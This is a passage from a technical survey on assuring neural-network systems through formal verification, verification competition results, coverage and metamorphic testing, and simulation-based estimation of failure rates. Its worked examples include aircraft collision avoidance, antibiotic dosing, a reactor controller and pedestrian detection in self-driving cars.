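The case that established this kind of proof was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs that describe the encounter, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex, one of the first sound and complete verifiers for deep networks. Such a property might require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

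The original proofs took from seconds to days, and a few attempts never finished. In a 2026 competition with a limit of 116 seconds per query, three verifiers answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47, each a specific encounter that engineers can examine.

These networks suit formal proof because they have few inputs. A proof can cover a large range of speeds, distances and angles, whereas a proof about an image network usually covers only small variations of one image. Like ACAS Xu, the reactor controller has few inputs.

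### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers from 11 teams performed. The organisers ran them all on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and time limits averaged just over two minutes per query. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, no answer earned nothing, and an incorrect result lost 150. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scored 100.

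α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400, as it has every year since 2021. It answered 94% of the queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. It answered 92% and gave no incorrect results. The field had grown since the previous year, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven verifiers.

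The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks.

| Networks | Adjustable numbers per network | Proved | Counterexample found | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
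| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size alone does not explain which queries the verifier could solve. It had no difficulty with the largest network, perhaps because some of those queries alter only a single pixel. It left more than a third of the queries on the vision transformers unsolved, although these networks are almost 2,000 times smaller than the largest one. Transformers multiply computed values together, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. The designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks removed the queries that simple bounds could already prove, so these percentages are not the share of ordinary images for which a proof is feasible.

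A baseline called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and uses adjustable linear bounds but never splits, proved 544 properties in the main track, just over a quarter of α,β-CROWN's total. Splitting probably accounts for much of the difference, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

Eight of the 13 verifiers returned at least one incorrect result. Agate returned 955, which its developer attributes largely to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT returned 94 and nnenum returned 58. The published totals count invalid counterexamples and false proofs together, although false proofs are much worse for safety. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result came on a benchmark that its own team had designed to expose unsound verifiers, by hiding counterexamples where ordinary searches tend to miss them.

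Even a perfect score can be weak evidence that a verifier is sound. On the vision transformer benchmark, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" could have done equally well. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

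An evaluator can reduce this risk by running two independently written verifiers on the same query. A stronger safeguard is a verifier that outputs a proof, which a small, separate program then checks. Ladner and colleagues list such proof checking as a long-term goal for the competition.

### From the network to the control loop

When a network controls a system, its outputs affect its later inputs, so a proof about the network alone doesn't show that the system stays safe. Reachability analysis covers the network and the system together. It starts with a set of possible states and computes, one control period at a time, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the time analysed.

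The computed sets are usually somewhat larger than the true ones because they are approximations, like the straight lines that replace a ReLU. This excess can grow from step to step, until the set includes unsafe states that the system could never reach. The result is then "unknown". Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces the excess but multiplies the computation.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an annual comparison of tools for this task. Four tools attempted up to 12 benchmarks, including an adaptive cruise controller that follows another car. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. For each car, position $x$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ follow

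$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{a} = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2$$

where a dot means the rate of change, $a_c$ is the commanded acceleration and the last term represents air drag. The analysis runs as follows, in metres and seconds:

1. The car in front starts at a position between 90 and 110, with a speed of 32 to 32.2. The following car starts between 10 and 11, with a speed of 30 to 30.2. The gap is therefore between 79 and 100.
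2. The car in front brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2. The following car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at its current speed, which is at most 52.3 metres at the start.
3. The tool bounds the network's command over all starting gaps and speeds.
4. It applies the equations for 0.1 seconds, allowing any command within those bounds, and obtains a set that contains every possible new state.
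5. It repeats the last two steps 50 times, to cover five seconds, and checks that the gap always exceeds the required distance.

All four tools proved the property in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds, but the property is not very demanding. By the same equations, a car that held its speed at 30.2 would still be about 67 metres behind after five seconds, and would come too close only a second or two later. The proof shows that the controller does not accelerate hard towards a braking car, but it is little evidence that the controller brakes well.

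The tools failed or ran slowly on harder benchmarks, even though none of the controllers had more than 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs. No tool could verify a spacecraft docking manoeuvre from the full set of starting states, although simulations suggested that the controller was safe. CROWN-Reach, a tool related to α,β-CROWN, had to split a small drone's starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. Verification can be much faster if the controller is trained to be robust. For a robot that steers around an obstacle, the tool CORA needed 2.3 seconds with such a controller, compared with 412 seconds with an ordinarily trained one.

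### A trustworthy model of the reactor

A reachability proof applies to the equations that model the plant, and the plant itself may behave differently. A small modelling choice can reverse the result. In the competition, three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into a safe range in time, assuming the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same network failed.

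For the reactor, the equations must describe how fast the reaction releases heat and how fast the coolant removes it. If the model allows for a 5% loss of heat transfer as deposits build up on the vessel wall, but the real loss reaches 20%, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the plant. Engineers can include the whole range from 0 to 20% in the model, but this enlarges the reachable sets and makes an "unknown" result more likely. They can also check the model against the plant's logs. Any recorded temperature outside the predicted set shows that the model is wrong.

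These proofs also cover only seconds of operation, while a reactor runs for weeks. Engineers can address this by finding an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. If they can prove that one control period starting anywhere in the set stays safe and ends in the set, the result extends to any number of periods. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 such queries, on systems with two to six state variables. Three verifiers solved all 12, proving six and refuting six. These queries covered the entire bounded state space, which is far more coverage than anyone can achieve for images.

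### Vancomycert, a proof with no time limit

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) combines an invariant with a proof to verify a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when its concentration in the blood is too high. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose.

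In their model of the patient, the concentration from one dose rises to a peak and then falls, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. Let $\kappa$ be the peak rise per unit of dose, $f(c)$ the dose that the network gives at concentration $c$, and $C_{\text{safe}}$ the highest safe concentration. The network has to satisfy

$$c + \kappa\, f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\text{safe}}$$

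Suppose the limit is 20 mg per litre and every 100 mg of the drug raises the peak by 1 mg per litre (invented figures). At a concentration of 14 mg per litre, the network may give at most 600 mg.

This condition is linear in the concentration and the dose, so an ordinary verifier, Marabou, can check it. Sirman and colleagues proved the rest by induction in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. When each new dose is given, the previous one has passed its peak, so the concentration from all earlier doses can only fall. The new dose adds no more than the remaining margin, so the concentration stays below the limit until the next dose. The same reasoning applies to every later dose.

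Sirman and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They treat the body as a single compartment, although more accurate models of vancomycin use several. They trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats patients. The Rocq proof assumes Marabou's result instead of checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. They also had to change the condition to suit Marabou, so that within 1% of the limit the network must output less than a tiny amount that they count as zero.

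The proof also has gaps in what it covers. It concerns only overdoses, so a network that gave every patient almost no drug would also pass. The model assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals normally infuse vancomycin for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The published theorem adds up only the concentrations from the controller's doses, which leaves out any drug already in the blood when treatment starts. The same argument would cover that drug if its concentration is falling, but the omission shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one.

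### Properties that are hard to state

The set of images that show a pedestrian is harder to write as a formula than a maximum concentration, so verification of image networks usually starts from a labelled picture and requires the answer to stay the same under small changes. In a VNN-COMP benchmark based on the object detector YOLO, for instance, at least one predicted box must still identify the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, using a much smaller version of the detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels.

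One response is to define the region through a second network that generates images. Another VNN-COMP benchmark has a generator that turns five numbers into a camera image of the road with a vehicle in it. One number is the distance to the vehicle, and the other four vary the surroundings. The property is that a network estimates the distance from the image to within a small margin. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 8 of the 21 queries and refuted it for 12. A similar generator could produce images of pedestrians. But the proof would hold only for images that the generator can produce, and the evaluator would need separate evidence that these resemble images from the car's camera.

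Another response is to prove simpler properties that are still useful. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed networks that predict how long a component will last. The properties to check include whether the output stays within an expected range under given conditions and whether the prediction changes in a consistent direction when certain inputs change. Seven verifiers answered all 62 queries. For the pedestrian detector, proving such properties could supplement tests on representative encounters but not replace them.

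### How many inputs the proofs cover

The proved regions around images are tiny. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, α,β-CROWN resolved 99 of 100 queries about indoor images from a moving camera, but the queries covered only movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. A camera on a moving car shakes far more than that. Ten thousand such proofs would cover almost none of the images the car's camera will capture, and the next frame of the same street would very likely lie outside all the proved regions.

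If the test images are a random sample from the operational profile, the share with a proof estimates a lower limit on robust accuracy, which is how often the network will be right on a new image and on every small alteration of it. A search for adversarial examples cannot provide this limit. Konstantin Kaulen used α,β-CROWN in this way on six networks trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

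One of the networks classified 83.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0% stayed correct when every pixel could change by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, and it ran out of time on 6.6%. The true share that stays correct is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6%. With a limit of 8 levels, a network of the same design classified 57.2% of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier proved that 35.5% stayed correct.

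These rates are far from showing that a network meets a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, which would require proofs for 2,995 random cases in a row. Verification is also slow. Across the six networks, the verifier reached the time limit 2,994 times, which would take about 35 days on a single machine running the queries one at a time. When the evaluator needs only the fraction of alterations that cause errors, the splitting method described earlier is usually more practical.

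### Rounding errors on real hardware

Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. The smallest output of the two-neuron network above is exactly 0.6, so a verifier could correctly prove that $y$ is at least 0.6. But a computer using standard 64-bit arithmetic returns 0.5999999999999999 when $x_1$ is 0.4 and $x_2$ is 0.3.

The order of the calculation can also change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, whereas subtracting first gives 1. Two processors that add up the same products in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the exact, full-precision network is the wrong target for verification, because nobody deploys it.

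VNN-COMP 2026 dealt with the problem by compromise. The organisers ran each proposed counterexample through one fixed version of the software. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that proposed the counterexample got full points. The organisers did not penalise verifiers that had proved the property, so two contradictory answers could both score. This is reasonable in a competition, but an evaluator should treat such a borderline case as unproved.

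One remedy is to make the verifier allow for rounding errors. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. Its competition results came from a machine with a graphics processor, so they may not all account for rounding. Developers also often store weights with fewer bits before installing a network, and the proof then has to cover the compressed version.

The simplest remedy is to prove slightly more than necessary. The original property, that $y$ is at least 0.58, leaves a margin of 0.02, which is far larger than any rounding error in that network. For the reactor, a margin of a tenth of a degree would normally be ample. It could be too small if the weights produced huge intermediate values that almost cancel, as in the example with 100 million. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but a malicious developer could choose them. An evaluator can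 check for them by using bound propagation to calculate an upper limit on the size of every value inside the network.

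## Searching for failures with generated inputs and simulated scenarios

Most proofs about image networks cover only tiny changes to known images, and a representative test contains few of the rare situations in which a good network fails. Evaluators therefore also generate inputs to search for failures, first in the network alone and then in the whole system in a simulator. Most of this is debug testing, but evaluators can also use a simulator to estimate a failure rate if they know how likely each simulated situation is in real use.

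### Generating and judging inputs for the network alone

Code coverage is of little use for networks, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input $x$ in the test set $T$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\left|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}\right|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all neurons, with outputs scaled from 0 to 1 within each layer. In a network of six neurons, one input might raise the outputs of four neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75. Coverage is then 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

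Published figures for neuron coverage also vary greatly. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, whereas *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can cover nearly all of them. Different thresholds and networks probably account for much of the gap.

Surprise adequacy measures how much the neuron outputs for a test input differ from those for the training data. A retinal photograph of an ordinary healthy eye would get a low score, and one showing a disease absent from the training data should get a high one. To measure coverage, the evaluator divides the range of scores into buckets and counts how many contain at least one test input. If a clinic's photographs fall only in the lowest three of ten buckets, the test set contains little that is unlike the training data.

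Mutation testing checks whether a test set can detect faults deliberately introduced into a network. The evaluator makes faulty versions of the network, called mutants, for instance by removing part of the training data or choosing a bad training setting. A test set "kills" a mutant if the mutant does clearly worse on it than the original. If a pedestrian detector trained without night images scores as well as the original, the mutant has survived, and the test set evidently needs more night images. Each mutant of this kind requires at least one new training run, so the method takes a lot of computation for large networks.

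None of these three measures determines whether an output is right. Metamorphic testing helps determine this without labels by checking whether the outputs for two related inputs are related as expected. If the detector finds a pedestrian on the left of an image, it should find one on the right of the mirror image. If the reactor's temperature reading rises and nothing else changes, the controller should not reduce cooling.

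The relation has to be true, and the automatic check has to apply it correctly. Tian's *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Applications* used two relations to find image classifications that relied on irrelevant features such as the background. With one relation, 96.4% of the flagged classifications were unreliable. With the other, 64.1% were, so more than a third of its alarms were false.

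A similar approach compares the outputs of different networks on the same input. *DeepXplore* looks for images on which several similarly trained networks disagree, and Tian searches for inputs on which a compressed network gives a different output from the original. Neither method can find an error that all the compared networks share.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption that a test set with higher neuron coverage is better. They took two standard attacks that alter images to cause errors and added a second goal, which rewards a more even spread of neuron activity. They varied the strength of this goal and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets for eight networks. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three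 properties of the test sets.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| How often the altered images cause errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

This is good evidence against using coverage as a target for generating tests. It is weaker evidence about recorded images, because adding a second goal to a search usually makes it do worse on the first goal. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

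Other studies mostly agree with them. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues reported that searches guided by coverage find fewer failures than searches guided by gradients, like the one for worst-case alterations described earlier. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed this. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier results looked better because the high-coverage tests came from searches for adversarial examples, which probably accounted for the faults found. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a weak correlation, as does a survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025).

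Proponents have responded with better measures. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) takes into account which neurons matter most to the network's decisions. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage, which measures how widely the neuron outputs in each layer vary, separately and together, without using a threshold. It did better than the older criteria in their experiments.

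*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova et al., 2026) argues that Neural Coverage does not qualify as a coverage criterion because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on test order. Shuffling one set of images changed it by up to 10.42%. The last layer also contributed over 89% of the total in every network tested, so the measure hardly reflects the other layers.

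Kim and colleagues object more broadly to how researchers evaluate coverage criteria. Most studies count only adversarial examples as faults, and Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion must give a lower score to images that an attack has altered without changing the network's answer. Kim and colleagues tried such images on 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The altered images killed 46 mutants and the original ones killed 44. That difference is too small to show the altered images are better tests, but it undermines the assumption that they are worse.

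Kim and colleagues also point out that a test set made up entirely of edge cases may reveal many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour. Coverage may still help an evaluator notice what a test set leaves out, but on this view it was never meant to predict how many failures the set finds. Kim and colleagues do mention one criterion, based on features of the inputs instead of neurons, that correlates strongly with fault detection. But no coverage percentage can be converted into a failure probability, because coverage does not account for how often each kind of input occurs.

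### From a description to a simulated crossing

A test of the detector alone cannot show whether the car stops in time. Scenario-based testing puts the whole driving system through a short, planned situation in a simulator, on a test track or on a road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list four levels of description, which for a pedestrian crossing might be:

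1. **Functional:** "A pedestrian steps into the road ahead of the car."
2. **Abstract:** the same event in a format that a computer can read.
3. **Logical:** a list of parameters with ranges, such as a car speed of 30 to 50 km/h, a pedestrian who steps out 15 to 35 metres ahead, and visibility that lets the detector find people at 20 to 40 metres.
4. **Concrete:** one value for each parameter, such as 40 km/h, 25 metres and 20 metres.

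For each concrete scenario, the simulator renders the camera image, runs the detector and the planner, moves the car and the pedestrian a fraction of a second forward, and repeats. The pass criterion in this case is that the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian.

This example uses a formula instead of a simulator. Suppose the car starts to react when the pedestrian is both in the road and within the detector's range, and the pedestrian stays in the road. The car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6.4 metres per second squared. At an initial speed of $v$ metres per second, the car stops in $v + v^2/12.8$ metres, which is 13.8 metres from 30 km/h, 20.8 from 40 and 29.0 from 50. These figures are invented, although the 29.0 metres matches the braking distance quoted earlier.

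| Pedestrian steps out at | Detector's range | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 20 m | Stops | Hits, unavoidable | Hits, unavoidable |
| 15 m | 40 m | Stops | Hits, unavoidable | Hits, unavoidable |
| 25 m | 20 m | Stops | Hits, detected late | Hits, unavoidable |
| 25 m | 40 m | Stops | Stops | Hits, unavoidable |
| 35 m | 20 m | Stops | Hits, detected late | Hits, detected late |
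| 35 m | 40 m | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Nine of the 18 scenarios end in a collision, but in six of those the car could not have stopped even if it had detected the pedestrian immediately. Counting every collision as a detector failure would therefore give nine failures, when the detector caused only three. The planner may still be at fault in those six collisions for driving too fast past a place where people step out.

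Other pass criteria are harder to define. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. Whether this is correct depends on how much it endangers others.

### Grid, random and optimising search

The table above is a small grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values for each parameter. Grids are easy to explain and repeat, but the number of scenarios grows quickly as parameters are added. With ten values per parameter, three parameters make 1,000 scenarios and ten make 10 billion. A grid can also miss failures that occur only between its points.

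Random search picks a value for every parameter at random, and the number of scenarios it needs does not depend on the number of parameters. If the values follow the operational profile, the share of scenarios that end in failure estimates the failure probability. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes how researchers obtain suitable distributions from recordings of ordinary driving. However, a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes an average of 100,000 simulations to find.

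An optimising search uses each result to choose the next scenario. It scores each scenario by how close the car came to failing, for example by the distance left when it stopped. The search could start with the scenario at the bottom left of the table, where the car stops with 21.2 metres to spare. Raising the speed to 50 km/h cuts this to 6.0 metres, and then reducing the detector's range to 25 metres causes a collision.

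Such searches tend to find many versions of the same failure, and some of their scenarios would practically never happen. They also slow down when there are many parameters. EpiTESTER, one of the tools covered in *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), reduces this slowdown by temporarily switching off the parameters that seem to matter least.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure rather than any failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at about 40 km/h. At every time step, the search program chose the acceleration of one or two pedestrians and the amount of error in the car's sensor readings. It lost points for each choice that departed from average behaviour. If the run ended without a collision, it lost another 10,000 points, plus more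 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The program therefore learned to cause collisions with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

The search exploited a known weakness in the driving program, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, found collisions that were more probable than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulation steps. But the calculated probability of a collision depends on the model of pedestrian behavior, and Koren and colleagues used a very simple one in which people on average keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. Under that model, a pedestrian stopping to pick up a dropped phone would count as very unlikely.

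The method needs no access to the driving program's internals, and one version only needs to control the simulator's random numbers. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used it to find likely near-collisions for a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. A variant looks for situations where one system fails and another does not, which would be useful for checking a retrained network against its predecessor.

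### Estimating a collision rate by simulation

An optimising search cannot give a failure rate, because it over-samples dangerous scenarios by an unknown amount relative to real operation. Importance sampling can give one because the amount of over-sampling is known and can be corrected for, but it requires some information about which scenarios cause failures.

O'Kelly and colleagues searched for dangerous events in simulated motorway traffic. They drew a batch of scenarios from a model of normal driving and picked out the most dangerous ones, judged by how many seconds the car was from a collision. They shifted the sampling towards scenarios like these, drew another batch, and repeated. They then estimated the probability of a dangerous event from the final batch, weighting the scenarios to correct for the shifted sampling. This was 2 to 20 times faster than plain random sampling.

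Subset simulation applies the splitting method described earlier to whole scenarios instead of changes to an image. For the crossing, let $m$ be the closest distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian:

$$P(\text{collision}) = P(m<10)\; P(m<5 \mid m<10)\; P(m<2 \mid m<5)\; P(m=0 \mid m<2)$$

If each of the four factors is 0.1, the probability of a collision is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 scenarios at each level, the evaluator runs 1,000 simulations at the first level and 900 at each of the other three, where 100 scenarios carry over from the level before, for a total of 3,700. Plain random sampling would need about 100,000 simulations to produce ten collisions.

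*Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation* (2011) notes that subset simulation needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so it suits neural networks as well as bridges or power grids. Like searches that alter images, it can miss failures that have no near misses leading up to them. For example, a vehicle whose detector completely fails to detect people in one kind of coat may hit them in scenarios that otherwise look safe.

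The largest reported reduction in testing comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers surrounded a self-driving car with simulated vehicles that nearly always drove as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a trained network could make the most threatening vehicle do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The network set the probability of the dangerous action, so the researchers could calculate how much each crash should count.

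Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing that happens in normal traffic affects the risk of a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the uninformative moments from the training data and joined up the rest, hence "dense" in the name. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3% of all time steps, and training made no progress without it.

| Test | Runs needed in normal traffic | Runs needed with the trained traffic |
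|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m per run | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track while a computer supplied virtual traffic around it. All the figures are for estimating the crash rate to within 30%. The speed-up is about 2,000 times in the simulations and over 100,000 times on the tracks.

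The motorway simulation gives the best evidence that the method is accurate. Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million episodes in normal traffic, and the crash rate and breakdown by crash type agreed with the method's estimates. The crash rates from the track have no such check, because driving 25 million runs there was not feasible and the baselines had to be calculated.

The speed-ups do not carry over directly to other systems. The number of plain random runs needed to estimate a crash rate to a given precision grows in proportion to the rarity of crashes, so the same method shows a larger speed-up on a safer car. The study also varied only the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, not the weather or lighting, which matter most to the pedestrian detector.

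In one of the study's failed experiments, the researchers trained the traffic in a more usual way. It caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. A low estimate from a learned sampler may therefore mean that the sampler has missed some kinds of crash.

### The case for a statistical foundation

Research on scenarios concentrates on finding failures, but the people who approve cars also need to know when testing is complete. Song and colleagues had practitioners rate 12 open questions on a five-point scale. The question of how to argue that testing is complete for a car driven by a single end-to-end network tied for the highest rating, at 4.4. A literature search then found one relevant study on that question. It also found 16 studies on how to test such cars, all of which generate critical scenarios.

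Covering every scenario on a list does not give the remaining probability of a crash. Zhao and colleagues, who include Strigini and Popov, argue that only statistics can provide it. They propose estimating the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario with the weighted sum from the earlier table of pedestrian encounters, using one row for each logical scenario. Testing could stop once that estimate is low enough, allowing for its uncertainty.

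They also question whether testing in planned scenarios always improves safety more than testing in ordinary driving. The following example uses their formulas with invented numbers. Suppose a car has a single fault, which affects one of 100 logical scenarios and causes a failure in 1% of that scenario's concrete cases. The maker can run 10,000 tests, either drawn at random from real driving or divided equally among the 100 scenarios, and will remove the fault if it appears.

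| | Affected scenario is 0.1% of driving | Affected scenario is 10% of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the fault with random tests | 10% | over 99.99% |
| Chance of finding it with 100 tests per scenario | 63% | 63% |
| Expected failures left per million scenarios, random tests | 9.0 | 0.05 |
| Expected failures left per million scenarios, 100 tests each | 3.7 | 366 |

Dividing the tests equally is better for the rare scenario and much worse for the common one. Real test teams would not divide them equally and would probably give common scenarios more tests. The example is still a good reason to record how often each scenario occurs, even when the only aim is to find faults.

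### Checking the simulator against the track

A failure rate measured in a simulator may differ from the real one. Zhao and colleagues suggest running similar scenarios on the road and in simulation, then checking whether the failure probabilities agree within a stated tolerance. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises the confidence to 91%. After the developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), which is just enough to meet the requirement.

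They then run 50,000 simulations and obtain a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator. With a tolerance of two percentage points between the simulated and real rates, the rate on the road could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

The problem is worse for rare failures. A detector that fails on 1 conflict in 1,000 has a 61% chance of handling 500 real conflicts without a failure, so there would be few or no real failures to use in the comparison. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that trust in the simulator must also come from the quality of its physics and its development.

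Failure rates on a track and in a simulator can also match even when the car fails in different scenarios. Suppose an evaluator runs the same 100 scenarios in both, and the car fails in ten on the track and ten in the simulator, but only four of those scenarios are the same. The simulator has missed six of the ten real failures. It is better to compare results scenario by scenario, and to treat a missed failure as more serious than a false alarm.

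Some of the disagreement may come from the parameters rather than the simulator. A recorded pedestrian may hesitate halfway across, while the logical scenario gives each pedestrian one constant speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) proposes simulating both the recorded movements and the simplified version to check whether they give the same pass or fail result. If the results often differ, the scenario needs more parameters, which makes every search harder.

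### What learned simulators change

Older driving simulators use the same technology as video games, with hand-built streets and programmed traffic. Newer ones use neural networks to reconstruct streets from camera recordings or to generate images outright. In Song and colleagues' review, practitioners gave a score of 4.2 out of 5 to the question of how to establish that any of these simulators are credible.

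Images from a generative network may look more like those from the car's camera, which removes one common reason for a detector to behave differently in simulation. But their errors are harder to notice. The network may produce a convincing wet street with the reflections in the wrong places, whereas badly drawn rain in a hand-built simulator usually looks wrong. The network is also least reliable for scenes that appear in few of its training recordings, and these are often the rare scenes that the evaluator wants to test. If the detector was trained on the same recordings, both networks may lack examples of the same scenes.

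The simulated people raise a similar problem. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their simulated drivers to imitate those in videos of American motorway traffic, and note that an accident probability is meaningful only if the model of normal traffic is accurate. Such videos contain very few crashes, so the simulated drivers' behaviour in the last second before a crash is largely extrapolated. Comparing average speeds and lane changes with real traffic would not test whether that behaviour is realistic.

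### Test rigs and digital twins for the reactor

A simulation of the reactor controller usually starts in software, with equations for the reaction and the cooling. The search methods are the same as for cars. The parameters might be the purity of the raw material, the cooling water temperature and the error in each sensor, and the score would be the highest temperature reached. In a related application, *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) uses subset simulation to estimate how likely a power grid is to become unstable after a disturbance.

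Engineers use a hardware-in-the-loop rig to test whether the controller works on its own computer, which software-only tests cannot show. They connect that computer to a second one that simulates the plant. The second computer sends electrical signals like those from real sensors, and the controller's valve commands go back into the simulation. This can reveal a command that arrives too late, a sensor reading in the wrong units or a fault in the connection, without exposing anyone to a runaway reaction.

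A rig has to run in real time. If each batch takes eight hours, the 2,995 failure-free batches needed to support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 would take about 2.7 years on one rig. It is more practical to search in software, which can run much faster, and then replay the most dangerous batches on the rig along with a random sample of ordinary ones. If the software and the rig disagree on the ordinary batches, the software results need correcting before anyone relies on the failure rate.

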